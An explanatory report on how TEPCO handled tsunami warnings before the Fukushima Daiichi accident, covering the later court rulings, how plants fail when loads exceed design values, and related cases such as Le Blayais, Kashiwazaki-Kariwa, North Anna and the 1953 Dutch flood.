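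That was the highest calculated level, and it occurred at the south-east edge of the ground on which Units 1 to 4 stood. On the east side, which faces the open sea, the calculated water level stayed below the ground level of 10 metres. Water would flow in from the south-east and stand about 2.6 metres deep near Unit 4's reactor building and about 2 metres near its turbine building.

Later that year, TEPCO used fault models of the Jogan earthquake to calculate a tsunami height of 8.7 to 9.2 metres at the seawater intake. The models came from a draft paper by the seismologist Kenji Satake and his team, which Satake had sent to TEPCO.

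| | Long-term evaluation | Jogan |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed earthquake | The 1896 earthquake, moved to the trench off Fukushima | The 869 earthquake, reconstructed from sand deposits |
| Magnitude | About 8.2, judged from the tsunami | About 8.4 |
| Highest calculated level | 15.7 m, at the south-east edge of the site | 8.7–9.2 m, at the seawater intake |
| Compared with the main site (10 m) | Up to 5.7 m above | 0.8–1.3 m below |
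| TEPCO explained it to NISA | March 2011 | August–September 2009 |

The Carnegie Endowment paper merges two calculations. It treats the 2008 simulations as a repeat of the 869 Jogan earthquake and reports that a 9-metre tsunami could run up to more than 15 metres. The Supreme Court's findings show that the higher figure came from the 1896 fault model. The difference affects how strong the warning was, because geologists had physical evidence of the Jogan tsunami, but the calculation based on it showed no flooding at the main site. The calculation that did show flooding there assumed an earthquake that had never been recorded off Fukushima.

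### The decision inside TEPCO

Much of what outsiders know about TEPCO's decision comes from engineers who testified at a criminal trial between 2017 and 2019, and from prosecutors' records that reached the courts in the same period. The official inquiries of 2011 and 2012 had published little of this information.

The civil engineers concluded from the 15.7-metre result that the plant needed new defences, and they began to study an offshore breakwater and a seawall on the site. Makoto Takao, a manager in the group, had told colleagues in other groups on 7 March 2008 to expect a tsunami of around 12 to 13 metres. When Masao Yoshida, the head of the nuclear asset management department, heard this, he remarked that it was much higher than earlier figures. Takao's superior, Toshiaki Sakai, took the remark as a sign of displeasure and told Takao to brief the managers earlier in future.

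The group presented its case on 31 July 2008 to Sakae Muto, the second most senior manager in the nuclear division. Muto decided to ask the JSCE to study the long-term evaluation and to leave the design height unchanged until the society finished. Takao testified that he had not expected this and that he "lost heart". His subordinate Toshimichi Kaneto testified that he knew of no technical material that could overturn the evaluation. Kaneto was fairly sure the society would also conclude that a large tsunami was possible, and he expected TEPCO to build defences eventually. Sakai saw the decision as a way of buying time.

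The managers disagreed with the engineers about the result. Kazuhiko Yamashita, the second in command of Yoshida's department, told prosecutors that the 15.7-metre figure made him uncomfortable and that he thought defences against such a tsunami were unrealistic. He admitted that there were no particular scientific grounds for setting aside the engineers' judgement. Yoshida, who described himself as almost an amateur in the subject, told the government's inquiry that academics might call such an earthquake possible, but that this was not enough to base a design on.

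Asking an expert body to review a disputed evaluation was reasonable in itself, but the decision was dangerous because TEPCO meanwhile kept the lower design height, built no temporary protection and did not tell the regulator about the result. On the committee's figures, the chance of a tsunami earthquake off Fukushima during a three-year study was about 0.6%. A manager might well think that small, but a standard of 1 in 10,000 a year allows only 0.03% over three years.

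The referral also blocked the engineers' next attempt, a proposal in the summer of 2009 for a team drawn from several groups and led by someone who understood the safety of the whole plant. The engineers could design seawalls themselves but did not know what would happen inside the reactor and turbine buildings if seawater reached them. When Sakai consulted the manager responsible for the seismic design of equipment, the manager questioned putting the problem to busy manufacturers without a settled water level, and Sakai had to agree. The level was unsettled only because Muto had referred it to the JSCE. No one set up the team. Some measures, such as placing a spare battery on high ground, did not need an exact level because they would have been useful in a flood of any depth.

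Okuyama attributes part of the failure to the way TEPCO worked. The civil engineers seem to have had only two chances to discuss the tsunami risk with Muto. Sakai encouraged his staff to take up smoking so they could meet managers in the smoking room, and he scolded Kaneto for presenting the 2009 proposal before winning over the other departments in private. Reactor specialists often rose to senior posts, while civil engineers did not.

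Okuyama compares the decision with the launch of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. Managers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's boosters, overruled engineers who feared that cold would affect the rubber seals. The comparison is imperfect, because Thiokol's managers had to decide overnight about a part they knew well, while TEPCO's had more than two years and faced real disagreement about how likely the earthquake was. Okuyama accepts that managers may overrule specialists after weighing costs and other considerations, but objects that TEPCO's managers did not fully understand the technical judgement they were rejecting.

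### What the regulator heard

In June 2009 a panel of NISA's advisers reviewed TEPCO's interim back-check report, which left tsunamis to the final report. Yukinobu Okamura, whose research centre had studied the Jogan deposits, asked why TEPCO had based its analysis on the 1938 earthquake and not mentioned the Jogan earthquake, which had caused a far larger tsunami. A TEPCO representative replied that the shaking from the Jogan earthquake had left little sign of damage. In July NISA accepted the interim report and asked TEPCO to respond appropriately as research on the Jogan tsunami progressed.

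TEPCO explained its Jogan calculation to NISA that August and September, and asked the JSCE to study this earthquake as well. Satake's published paper gave TEPCO a reason to wait, because it concluded that more surveys were needed to settle on a fault model. TEPCO then looked for tsunami deposits itself and reported in January 2011 that it had found no Jogan sand in southern Fukushima Prefecture. This was weak evidence against a large tsunami there, because a large tsunami often leaves no lasting sand at a given spot.

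NISA did not order TEPCO to improve the plant's defences. In February 2011 it allowed Unit 1 to operate for ten more years, after a review that covered ageing equipment but did not reconsider the tsunami hazard.

By then the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion was preparing a second edition of its evaluation that would include the Jogan deposits. On 22 February Takao warned Muto by email that NISA might issue instructions to plant owners, depending on what the Headquarters published. On 3 March engineers from TEPCO and other power companies met the ministry officials who were preparing the text. The draft stated that huge tsunamis had struck the coast from southern Miyagi to central Fukushima several times. TEPCO asked the officials to change the wording because readers might conclude that earthquakes like Jogan had happened repeatedly. In their revised draft of 8 March, the officials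 added that there was not enough data to tell whether they had.

The sand layers were strong evidence of how often large tsunamis had come ashore, which is what a plant's owner needed to know. The added sentence was still defensible as a statement about earthquakes, because sand layers cannot show that the same fault broke each time.

TEPCO told NISA about the 15.7-metre calculation on 7 March 2011, almost three years after receiving it and four days before the tsunami.

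### If TEPCO had prepared only for Jogan

A 9.2-metre tsunami would have risen 5.2 metres above the ground beside the seawater pumps and 3.1 metres above the highest official estimate of 6.1 metres. The pumps carried the reactors' heat to the sea and cooled most of the emergency diesel generators. At a minimum, preparing for a repeat of the Jogan tsunami would have meant protecting the pumps with a wall or watertight housings, or providing another way to remove heat. The main buildings, at 10 metres, would have appeared safe, so TEPCO would have had no reason to seal them or to move the batteries, generators and switchboards they housed. On 11 March 2011 the water around those buildings was up to 5.5 metres deep, so a plant prepared only for a 9.2-metre tsunami would probably still have lost its power.

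However, the 8.7 to 9.2 metres was a preliminary result, not yet a design height. The fault the geologists modelled was close to the smallest that fit the sand deposits, and the JSCE method, which on average gave twice the historical heights, would probably have raised the result. A 9% increase would have raised 9.2 metres to the level of the main site. If TEPCO had treated Jogan like the earthquakes already in its design basis, it would very probably have had to plan for water among the main buildings, even without the disputed evaluation.

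In January 2024 the Tokyo High Court ruled that an earthquake the size of Jogan did not make a tsunami above the site level foreseeable, according to a case summary from Japan's Ministry of Justice, *福島第一原発事故損害賠償請求控訴、同附帯控訴事件*. The ruling agrees with TEPCO's preliminary figure but gives little weight to the uncertainty that the design method required engineers to allow for.

### Onagawa and Tokai Daini

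Two other plants on the same coast kept enough power and cooling to shut down safely. The table compares them with Fukushima Daiichi. Heights are relative to each plant's own reference level, and these levels differ by less than a metre.

| Plant | Main site level | Protection by March 2011 | Tsunami in 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onagawa | 14.8 m | High ground, chosen around 1970 | Up to 13.8 m on the slope |
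| Fukushima Daiichi | 10 m | Pumps protected to about 6 m, in 2002 and 2009 | 13.1 m before landfall, 14–15 m among the buildings |
| Tokai Daini | About 8 m | Pump wall raised from 4.9 m to 6.1 m in 2010 | About 5.4 m |

Tohoku Electric Power chose Onagawa's site level when surveys of old documents suggested a tsunami of only about 3 metres. Yanosuke Hirai, a former vice-president of the company, argued for high ground with the Jogan tsunami in mind. At Fukushima Daiichi, TEPCO had lowered a bluff from about 30 metres to 10 metres, which put the buildings on firmer rock and reduced the height it had to pump seawater.

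Onagawa stayed safe partly because of Hirai and partly because of luck. The earthquake lowered the coast by about a metre, so the water came close to the top of the slope. Seawater also rose through a channel into the basement of Unit 2 and disabled the cooling of two of its diesel generators. If the company had relied on its first estimate and built as low as TEPCO did, the tsunami would have flooded the plant.

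Tokai Daini, south of Fukushima in Ibaraki Prefecture, is a better test of what a smaller and later improvement could do. The prefecture published a new tsunami forecast in 2007, and the plant's owner, the Japan Atomic Power Company, raised the wall around the seawater pumps in response. The 2011 tsunami would have overtopped the old wall by about half a metre. Water still entered one of the two pump pits, where workers had not finished sealing the pipe openings, and disabled a pump that cooled one of the three diesel generators. The other pit stayed dry. The Carnegie Endowment judges that without this work the plant would almost certainly have lost all three generators.

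The wall at Tokai Daini would not have kept out the tsunami that reached Fukushima Daiichi. But the plant's operator revised its tsunami estimate and built most of the protection in about three years, and it had started sealing vulnerable rooms before anyone knew this would be necessary.

### Was the accident preventable?

James Acton and Mark Hibbs argue in their Carnegie Endowment paper that the accident was preventable. They believe that TEPCO and NISA might have predicted a much larger tsunami if they had followed international practice in using prehistoric evidence and computer modelling. They also argue that TEPCO could have protected the plant without an accurate prediction, by moving emergency power to higher ground, putting it in watertight bunkers, or adding a backup way to remove heat. European plants had strengthened their defences in this way after the flood at Blayais in 1999,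 and Japanese plant owners knew about it.

Synolakis and Kânoğlu reach the same conclusion from the tsunami catalogues and the research on maximum magnitudes after 2004.

TEPCO regards the 15.7-metre figure as a trial calculation, because its engineers had no established source model for the sea off Fukushima and borrowed a fault from another part of the trench. The 2011 earthquake was also far larger than either calculation assumed. In 2012 the company's inquiry concluded that its employees could not have imagined such a tsunami. A group of engineers led by Takafumi Anegawa thought this showed too little remorse and wrote a more critical report, which TEPCO published in 2013 over objections from other departments. In lawsuits, the company continued to defend its earlier precautions as appropriate.

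The warnings are easier to pick out in hindsight than they were for the people who received them. Acton and Hibbs concede this, writing only that good practice "might" have revealed the danger. The clearest reason to be cautious about hindsight is that the earthquake's magnitude of 9.0 surprised most seismologists.

The case against TEPCO does not depend on anyone predicting that magnitude. By the summer of 2008, its specialists had a result showing that an earthquake a government committee considered possible would flood the main site, and its managers had no scientific reason to reject it. This justified reporting the result and protecting the batteries and switchboards while the experts debated, though it did not by itself prove that TEPCO should build an expensive seawall at once. It is less certain whether such measures would have withstood the much larger tsunami of 2011, and this became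 the main question in the lawsuits against the state.

### What the courts decided

People who had fled the radiation sued TEPCO and the government. Japanese law made TEPCO liable for the damage its plant caused, whether or not it was at fault. The evacuees could win against the government only by showing that NISA's ministry had failed in its duty and that an order from the minister would have prevented the accident. Four of these suits reached the Supreme Court together. High courts had found the state liable in three of them, according to the industry association JAIF, but in June 2022 the Supreme Court ruled for the state by three votes to one.

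The judges did not decide whether the minister should have acted, because they concluded that an order would probably not have prevented the accident. They reasoned that because Japanese plants before 2011 dealt with tsunamis by keeping the site dry, TEPCO would most likely have obeyed an order by building a seawall to stop the tsunami in the 2008 calculation. That tsunami came over the edge of the site only from the south-east, so the wall would have been strongest there. In 2011 the water also came in from the east and stood 5.5 metres deep around the buildings, compared with at most 2.6 metres in the calculation, so it would probably have flooded the plant despite the wall.

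This argument is persuasive about the wall but less so about other measures. Justice Kanno Hiroyuki, who agreed with the majority, wrote that before the accident no experts had regarded watertight buildings as a reliable defence. But TEPCO's account lists watertight buildings among its improvements of 2002, and the owner of Tokai Daini was sealing its pump rooms when the tsunami struck. However, doors designed for 2.6 metres of water would have faced about twice that depth, and whether they held would have depended on their safety margin. Justice Miura Mamoru dissented and would have held the state liable, partly because he thought watertight buildings could have prevented the accident.

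Justice Kusano Koichi, who also voted with the majority, considered whether the smaller tsunami calculated in 2008 would have caused an accident. If so, he thought, it might be fair to hold the state responsible even though the real tsunami was larger. After examining each unit, he concluded that an accident would probably not have happened. A tsunami earthquake shakes the ground only gently, so the outside power lines would have survived. The water at Unit 1 would have been less than a metre deep, and that unit could then have supplied power to Unit 2. Unit 3 was drawing outside power through Unit 2 on the day of the real tsunami because of construction work, and Unit 4's reactor contained no fuel. A designer could not have relied on these last two conditions, which existed by chance in March 2011.

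A month later, the Tokyo District Court ruled very differently in a case brought by 48 TEPCO shareholders. It ordered four former executives, including Muto, to pay the company 13.3 trillion yen, the first time a court had held TEPCO's former managers liable (Johnston, 2022, *Former Tepco executives ordered to pay ¥13 trillion to company over Fukushima*). The court considered the long-term evaluation credible enough to require action. It found that TEPCO could have made important rooms watertight in about two years, less than the time between the July 2008 meeting and the tsunami. *'Angry' court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs' inaction* (Asahi Shimbun, 2022) adds that, according to the judges, TEPCO had already sealed some rooms at Fukushima Daiichi, and other companies had done the same at their plants.

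In the criminal case, three executives faced charges of professional negligence over injuries to workers and the deaths of 44 hospital patients during the evacuation. Public prosecutors had declined to bring charges, but a citizens' panel twice voted to overrule them, according to *News Watch*, published by the Japanese anti-nuclear group CNIC. The court-appointed lawyers who took over argued that the executives should have shut the plant down until its defences were ready. They did not claim that TEPCO could have finished a seawall in time.

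That choice made the case harder to win because the Tokyo High Court held that a company with a legal duty to supply electricity could be required to stop a plant only if the danger was fairly clear. The court upheld the executives' acquittals in January 2023, and the Supreme Court did the same on 5 March 2025. The Supreme Court accepted that the evaluation did not show a "realistic possibility" of a tsunami above the site level, citing its low reliability rating and the fact that other government agencies had not fully adopted it.

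Requiring a realistic possibility is a much stricter test than the ones nuclear engineers use. Designers have to plan for events with a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, which would rarely seem realistic to a manager. A criminal court has good reason to be strict before convicting, but the acquittals do not show that TEPCO's design basis was adequate. Kusano agreed with the acquittals but suggested that prosecutors might have charged the executives with failing to report the 2008 calculation promptly to the government. No court considered that charge because the prosecution had not brought it.

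On 6 June 2025 the Tokyo High Court overturned the shareholders' victory. It ruled that the executives could not have foreseen the tsunami from the 2002 evaluation, according to JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025). CNIC reports that the judges also gave weight to how a shutdown would have affected electricity supply and prices. The shareholders, who had sought 22 trillion yen, said they would appeal to the Supreme Court, according to the news site TerraDaily. The Supreme Court had apparently not ruled on the appeal by early December 2026.

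Lower courts have continued to follow the 2022 judgment in suits against the state. *今回御報告する訴訟の一覧* (2026), a list of lawsuits from Japan's education and science ministry (MEXT), shows that a Supreme Court decision of 22 January 2026 made eight high-court judgments in evacuees' suits final, including the one on Jogan. In September 2026 the Osaka District Court ordered TEPCO to pay about 90 million yen to 103 evacuees but cleared the government, according to Jiji Press's *Osaka Court Orders TEPCO to Pay 90 M. Yen for Nuclear Evacuations* (2026). The district court relied on the Supreme Court's reasoning that the accident might well have happened even if the government had ordered TEPCO to act.

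## How plants fail when a load exceeds the design value

The harm done when a load exceeds its design value depends on how steeply the chance of failure rises beyond that value. Two loads exceeded their design values at Fukushima Daiichi on 11 March 2011. During the earthquake, TEPCO recorded horizontal accelerations 26% above the design value at Unit 2, 15% above it at Unit 3 and 21% above it at Unit 5, but the running reactors shut down automatically and the emergency generators started. The tsunami arrived about 50 minutes later and within five minutes had disabled all but one of the working generators.

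### Fragility curves

A *fragility curve* gives the chance that a plant, or one part of it, fails at each level of load. Analysts usually assume that the capacity, the load at which failure occurs, follows a lognormal distribution. Two numbers then describe the curve: the median capacity m, at which the chance of failure is 50%, and the spread β, the standard deviation of the logarithm of the capacity. For earthquakes, β is generally between 0.3 and 0.6. If m is twice the design load and β is 0.4, the chance of failure is 4% at the design load, 24% at one and a half times that load, 50% at twice and 84% at three times.

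To find how often the plant fails, the analyst multiplies the hazard curve H(a), the yearly frequency of loads above a, by f(a), the probability density of the capacity, and adds up the products over all values of a:

P = ∫ H(a) f(a) da

Hadjian, in *Extension of Seismic Zonation Maps for Design at Any Preselected Failure Probability*, sets out a shortcut that the engineers Kennedy and Short derived in 1994. They approximate the hazard curve by a power law, H(a) = c·a^(−k), which is a straight line on logarithmic scales. The slope k is 1/log₁₀ A, where A is the factor by which the load must grow for its frequency to fall tenfold. Substituting x = ln a turns the power law into c·e^(−kx). Since x follows a normal distribution with mean ln m and standard deviation β, the average of e^(−kx) is m^(−k)·e^(k²β²/2). If D is the design load and H_D the yearly frequency with which the load exceeds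 it, the result is

P = H_D × (m/D)^(−k) × e^(k²β²/2)

Suppose that the load exceeds the design value once in 10,000 years and that the frequency falls tenfold when the load doubles. Then k is 1/log₁₀ 2, or 3.32. A plant that fails as soon as the load passes the design value has a failure frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year. A plant that fails at exactly twice the design load has a frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year. If the median failure load is twice the design load and the spread is 0.4, the last factor in the formula is 2.4, so the frequency is about 2.4 in 100,000 a year.

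The spread in capacity raises the failure frequency because moderate overloads are much more common than extreme ones. A plant weaker than expected therefore adds more risk than an equally unlikely stronger one removes. In the example, about half of the failure frequency comes from the 10% of cases in which the true capacity is below 1.2 times the design load. With a spread of 0.6, the frequency would be 7.3 in 100,000, and the margin would lose most of its benefit.

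One remedy is to set a requirement for the weak end of the curve. The US Department of Energy's seismic standard, DOE (2002), requires the load with a 10% chance of causing failure to be at least the design load multiplied by 1.5 and by a scale factor. With a scale factor of 1 and the hazard slope in the example, a plant that just meets this rule has a failure frequency between 1.1 and 1.5 in 100,000 for any spread from 0.3 to 0.6.

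Real hazard curves bend downward on logarithmic scales, so the straight line tends to overstate the risk. In one of Hadjian's test cases with a spread of 0.4, the formula gave a risk of 2.7 in 10,000, and numerical integration of the curved hazard gave 2.4 in 10,000. An error in H_D can matter far more. If the load actually exceeds the design value once in 1,000 years, the plant in the example fails ten times as often as its designers calculated.

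In the formula, the chance of failure rises smoothly with the load, but some loads produce a *cliff-edge effect*, in which a small increase causes a large jump in damage. Floods often have this effect. A basement stays dry until the water reaches an opening, and a switchboard fails soon after the water touches it. The fragility curve is then almost vertical, and the margin is the distance between the design water level and the lowest opening.

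### Five minutes at Fukushima Daiichi

The seawater pumps at Fukushima Daiichi were at O.P. +4 metres, the buildings of Units 1 to 4 at +10 metres, and those of Units 5 and 6 at +13 metres. Most of the generators were in the basements of the turbine buildings. The basement floors at Units 1 to 3 were at +1.9 metres, lower than the pumps on the shore, according to TEPCO's *Additional examination of station black-out due to tsunami*.

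The earthquake had cut all six outside power lines, so the plant depended on its generators. TEPCO's *Arrival times of tsunami at the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station site* uses photographs, computer records and a simulation to reconstruct what followed. Large-scale flooding of the 10-metre ground began at about 15:36:17, and the water soon rose to about 15 metres. The table combines the times from the two analyses.

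| Time | Equipment lost | Location |
|---|---|---|
| About 15:36–15:37 | Seawater pumps of Units 1, 2 and 5 | Shore, 4 m |
| Before 15:37 | One of Unit 1's two emergency switchboards | Ground floor, 10.2 m |
| 15:37:40 | Unit 2, generator A | Basement, 1.9 m |
| 15:38:40 and 15:39:30 | Unit 3, generators A and B | Basement, 1.9 m |
| 15:40:02 and 15:40:13 | Unit 5, generators A and B | Basement, 4.9 m |
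| 15:40:38 | Power from Unit 2, generator B | Ground floor of a separate building |

Unit 1's switchboard failed early because workers had opened a protective door for scheduled work and left it open when they evacuated after the earthquake. The tsunami and its debris broke the shutter behind the door. The exact times when Unit 1's generators failed are unknown because the recorder lost power. Unit 4's recording systems were out of service for replacement.

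A commission of the Japanese parliament suggested that the earthquake might have disabled one of Unit 1's generators at Fukushima Daiichi. TEPCO has an interest in blaming the tsunami, but its records support that explanation. Both of the unit's generators were still at normal voltage at 15:36:59, long after the main shock, and no aftershock coincided with their failure. Across the site, equipment farther along the water's path generally failed later.

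Batteries were the last source of power for instruments and controls. The Carnegie Endowment reports that water disabled them at Units 1 and 2, while those at Unit 3 lasted about 30 hours, though they were built for eight. The main control room of Units 1 and 2 lost all its instruments, and the operators took almost three hours to restore some. By then, fuel damage at Unit 1 was beginning or about to begin. Fuel damage at Unit 3 began about 43 hours after the earthquake, and at Unit 2 about 77 hours after it.

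A replacement generator alone would not have solved the problem, because the flood had also damaged the seawater pumps and the switchboards through which workers could have connected outside power.

### Why the spare generators failed together

Plants have spare generators because any one of them may fail to start. Suppose each has a 2% chance of failing when needed. If the failures are independent, two generators both fail 0.04% of the time, and three all fail 0.0008% of the time. Now suppose a flood disables every generator on one in 1,000 of the occasions when the plant needs them. The chance of losing them all is then at least 0.1%, however many the owner installs. The loss of several supposedly independent safeguards through one cause is called a *common-cause failure*.

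The flood at Fukushima Daiichi stopped the generators in several different ways:

- Generator A at Unit 2 needed seawater for cooling. The flood probably stopped its cooling pump, and a protective relay shut the generator down a minute later.
- At Unit 3, seawater may have entered the engine of generator A through its air intake.
- The generators at Unit 5 stayed dry, but the flood stopped them either by disabling their cooling pumps or by entering an electrical room through underground cable ducts and wetting their control panels.
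- Generator B at Unit 2 was air-cooled and above ground. It was still producing normal voltage after its circuit breaker opened, but a switchboard between it and the equipment it served had short-circuited, probably because of flooding.

These generators differed in cooling and location, but each depended on equipment that the same water could reach. Yukiteru Naka, a former General Electric engineer who helped design three of the units, told The Japan Times (2011) that he and many colleagues had wondered since at least the mid-1980s why the generators and batteries were still in the basements.

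The generator that survived belonged to Unit 6. It was air-cooled, like generator B at Unit 2, but it stood on ground 3 metres higher and its switchboard remained usable. Operators later ran a cable from Unit 6 to Unit 5, and both reactors reached a safe cold shutdown.

At Fukushima Daini, 12 kilometres to the south, the loss of shared equipment disabled more generators than direct flooding did. TEPCO's *The Current Statuses of Unit 1-4 Emergency Diesel Generators (D/G)* reports that the tsunami flooded three of the 12 generators and made six more unavailable by reaching equipment they relied on, such as power panels and pumps. The plant avoided a meltdown with the three remaining generators and, as Synolakis and Kânoğlu record, one of its four outside power lines.

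Fukushima Daiichi had two cliff edges, one at the pumps and one at the main buildings. If the water had stopped at 9 metres, it would have disabled the pumps and the seawater-cooled generators, but the batteries, switchboards and air-cooled generators would probably have stayed dry, unless water entered through ducts from the shore. A plant can survive the loss of its pumps for a time if it still has power. At the Madras plant in 2004, the sea rose 1.9 metres above the pump-house floor and flooded the pumping equipment, but operators shut the reactor down safely.

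The main buildings stood at 1.6 times the last official tsunami height of 6.1 metres, a margin of nearly 4 metres. With the illustrative hazard slope from the worked example, water would reach them about a fifth as often as it reached the design height. Extra height can therefore provide little protection when almost everything fails at the same level.

### The flood at Le Blayais

On the night of 27 December 1999, a storm drove waves from the Gironde estuary over the dikes of the Blayais plant in south-western France. Water flooded the basements of two fuel buildings, and the incident led to the shutdown of two of the four reactors, according to EPTA's *Monitoring safety and security in nuclear installations*. The authorities rated the incident level 2 on the seven-level international scale for nuclear events.

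The method for setting the design flood had left out waves on top of the design water level. According to France's nuclear regulator, ASNR, engineers had to compare three combinations for a plant on an estuary: a 1,000-year river flood with a very high tide, a large river flood and a dam failure with a moderate tide, and a 1,000-year storm surge with a very high tide. The highest of the three set the design water level. After the flood, the plant's owner, EDF, recalculated the levels at all its sites and added other causes of flooding.

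ASNR points out that a flood can also cut off outside power, block the supply of cooling water and isolate the site from help. At Le Blayais the water entered only part of the plant. The event therefore differed from Fukushima Daiichi mainly in how much water came in and which rooms it reached, and its outcome is weak evidence of how the plant would have fared in a deeper flood.

### Shaking above the design value

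On 16 July 2007 a magnitude 6.6 earthquake struck 16 kilometres from Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, TEPCO's seven-reactor plant on the Sea of Japan. Johnson's *Niigata-Chuetsu-Oki Earthquake of 16 July 2007 and Kashiwazaki-Kariwa NPP* lists the peak accelerations at the base of each reactor building. They exceeded the design values by the most at Unit 2 and the least at Unit 6. Four years later a magnitude 5.8 earthquake struck 18 kilometres from the North Anna plant in Virginia. NRC (2011) gives a best estimate of the peak acceleration there but warns that it is uncertain. The table compares horizontal accelerations as fractions of gravity (g).

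| Plant | Peak acceleration | Design value | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, Unit 1 | 0.69 g | 0.28 g | 2.5 |
| Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, Unit 2 | 0.62 g | 0.17 g | 3.6 |
| Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, Unit 6 | 0.33 g | 0.27 g | 1.2 |
| North Anna | About 0.26 g | 0.12 g (on rock) | About 2.2 |

When the July 2007 earthquake struck Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the four reactors that were running or starting up shut down automatically, and the plant never lost outside power. The IAEA's *Preliminary Findings and Lessons Learned from the 16 July 2007 Earthquake* (2007) found no visible damage to safety equipment. Elsewhere on the site, a transformer caught fire, soil settled and oil leaked. Small amounts of radioactive material escaped, giving doses well below the legal limit for normal operation.

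The damage at North Anna was also minor. Li and Manoly (2012), in *GI 199 and 2011 Mineral, VA Earthquake Impact to North Anna*, describe hairline cracks in walls and report that 115-ton casks of spent fuel slid as far as 11.4 centimetres. Broken transformer parts cut off outside power, and all four emergency generators started. One later leaked coolant and had to stop (NRC, *North Anna Power Station Restart Action Plan*, 2011).

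Damage from shaking usually has a less sharp threshold than damage from flooding. Steel can bend and concrete can crack without losing all their strength, and engineers add conservative assumptions at several stages of design. But an earthquake loads every part of a site at once. At Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the same light fittings failed in the control rooms of two units, and the ducts to the exhaust stacks shifted at five. The IAEA treats these as examples of common-cause failure, though they happened to involve equipment that was not essential to the reactors.

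### Do survived exceedances prove large margins?

Kashiwazaki-Kariwa had real margin above its nominal design earthquake, but the 3.6 ratio of earthquake load to design load at Unit 2 exaggerates how far the earthquake tested the plant. The IAEA compared accelerations on the floors where instruments had recorded them and found very little difference between the observed values and the values designers had calculated. Static forces based on the building code, rather than the design earthquake, often governed the strength of Japanese plants. The structures had therefore been built for larger forces than the nominal figure implies, and the earthquake did not show how far beyond those forces they could go.

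Peak acceleration can also be a poor measure of damage. At North Anna, the strong shaking lasted only a few seconds. *Cumulative absolute velocity*, which adds up the acceleration over the whole earthquake, reached at most 0.172 g-seconds, less than a third of the 0.588 g-seconds for the design earthquake. Reviewers had also assessed the plant against a 0.3 g earthquake in the 1990s, which provided separate evidence of margin. Li and Manoly also cite studies suggesting that most seismic risk at such plants comes from shaking 2 to 5 times the design level.

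The number of survivals is also small. In the two years before the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa earthquake, shaking had exceeded the design values at two other Japanese plants without damaging safety equipment, according to the IAEA. Adding Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, North Anna and the shaking at Fukushima Daiichi makes five. If each exceedance had the same chance of causing a serious failure, five survivals would give a 95% upper bound of 45% on that chance. Counting all seven reactors at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa separately would lower the bound, but their outcomes were not independent because they shared one earthquake, one owner and similar designs. Even five may be too high, because nobody has been able to fully inspect the damaged reactors at Fukushima Daiichi for harm from the shaking.

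A plant can look undamaged and still have been weakened. The IAEA team had less than three days to walk through seven units, and nobody had yet examined the reactor vessels or fuel. The team warned that hidden damage might make a component fail in a later accident. A third IAEA mission, in December 2008, confirmed that the plant had performed safely, which makes serious hidden damage less likely. A broken fire-water pipe had also let water into the Unit 1 reactor building, and the first team noted that such flooding could have disabled safety equipment. An earthquake can therefore bring a plant close to the water level at which safety equipment fails, even when its walls and pipes have ample strength.

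The earthquakes provide moderate evidence of seismic margin, most of it from knowing why the structures were stronger than their nominal design. They provide almost no evidence about floods, because a building whose walls withstand three times their design shaking can still have a switchboard in a basement that floods. The Carnegie Endowment's broader conclusion that margins are probably sufficient for most beyond-design-basis events is harder to support because it covers both hazards.

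A safety margin cannot correct a mistaken hazard estimate. Li and Manoly saw no immediate safety concern at American plants after the North Anna earthquake, but they supported reassessing the earthquake hazard. Companies applying to build new reactors beside existing ones had generally calculated stronger design earthquakes than those used for the existing plants.

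## Exceedances in flood defences and power systems

Dikes, floodwalls and power grids also have design values, and their failures have caused more disasters than those of nuclear plants. The design values in the four cases below were the highest flood on record, a hypothetical hurricane, a 100-year river flow and a worst-case winter scenario.

### The Netherlands, 1953

On 1 February 1953 a storm surge breached the dikes of the south-western Netherlands in about 500 places, flooded some 1,300 square kilometres and killed 1,835 people. These figures come from the final report of the Delta Committee (1962), which the government appointed less than three weeks after the flood to plan new defences. At Hook of Holland the sea reached 3.85 metres above NAP, the Dutch reference level, close to mean sea level. The highest level previously measured there was 3.28 metres, in 1894.

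*Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention* (Van Dantzig, 1956) reports that, until a few decades earlier, Dutch engineers had built dikes to withstand the highest flood yet seen at each place. This rule is less safe than it seems. If the years are independent and the climate is steady, the highest flood in n + 1 years is equally likely to fall in any of them. The chance that next year will break an n-year record is therefore 1/(n + 1), or about 1% after a century.

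The state had a better estimate well before 1953. In 1939 the engineer P. J. Wemelsfelder plotted the high tides at Hook of Holland from 1888 to 1937 and found that their frequency fell exponentially with height. A government committee formed the same year calculated that the defences should allow for a level of about 4 metres there by 2000, and that long stretches of dike were too low. Engineers used its figures for new dikes in North Brabant from 1940, but most of the old dikes stayed as they were, which the Delta Committee attributes to the very high cost of improving them. The 1953 flood overwhelmed the dikes even though it peaked 15 centimetres below the level the government committee had calculated.

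### How 5 metres became the 10,000-year level

The new committee began by asking how much worse the 1953 storm could have been. The storm had added a surge of 3.04 metres to a tide of 0.81 metres. If it had come two weeks earlier, the tide could have been 0.44 metres higher. The surge had also been 0.26 metres greater a few hours before high water, and a slightly different storm track could have raised the sea further still. The committee therefore chose 5 metres above NAP as its starting point, and only then asked mathematicians how often the sea would exceed it.

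The record gave little basis for estimating how often the sea would reach 5 metres at Hook of Holland. In the century up to 1958, it had passed 3 metres there only twice. The committee drew several curves that all fitted the lower floods, and chose one that put the frequency of a 5-metre level at about 1 in 10,000 a year. The Mathematical Centre in Amsterdam, where Van Dantzig worked, found the figure acceptable but on the low side.

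One reason for doubt was that the highest floods lay above Wemelsfelder's line, as if a different type of storm had caused them. When Van Dantzig's colleagues analysed only storms that followed a particular track, the rise in water level that halves the frequency of exceedance grew from 21 to 25 centimetres. The sea had passed 2.91 metres seven times in the century, and extrapolating from there gives a 10,000-year level of 4.9 metres with the smaller figure and 5.3 metres with the larger. Sampling error adds far more uncertainty. The 95% interval that de Valk and van den Brink cite for this level is nearly 4 metres wide, and its lower end is below the level of the 1953 flood.

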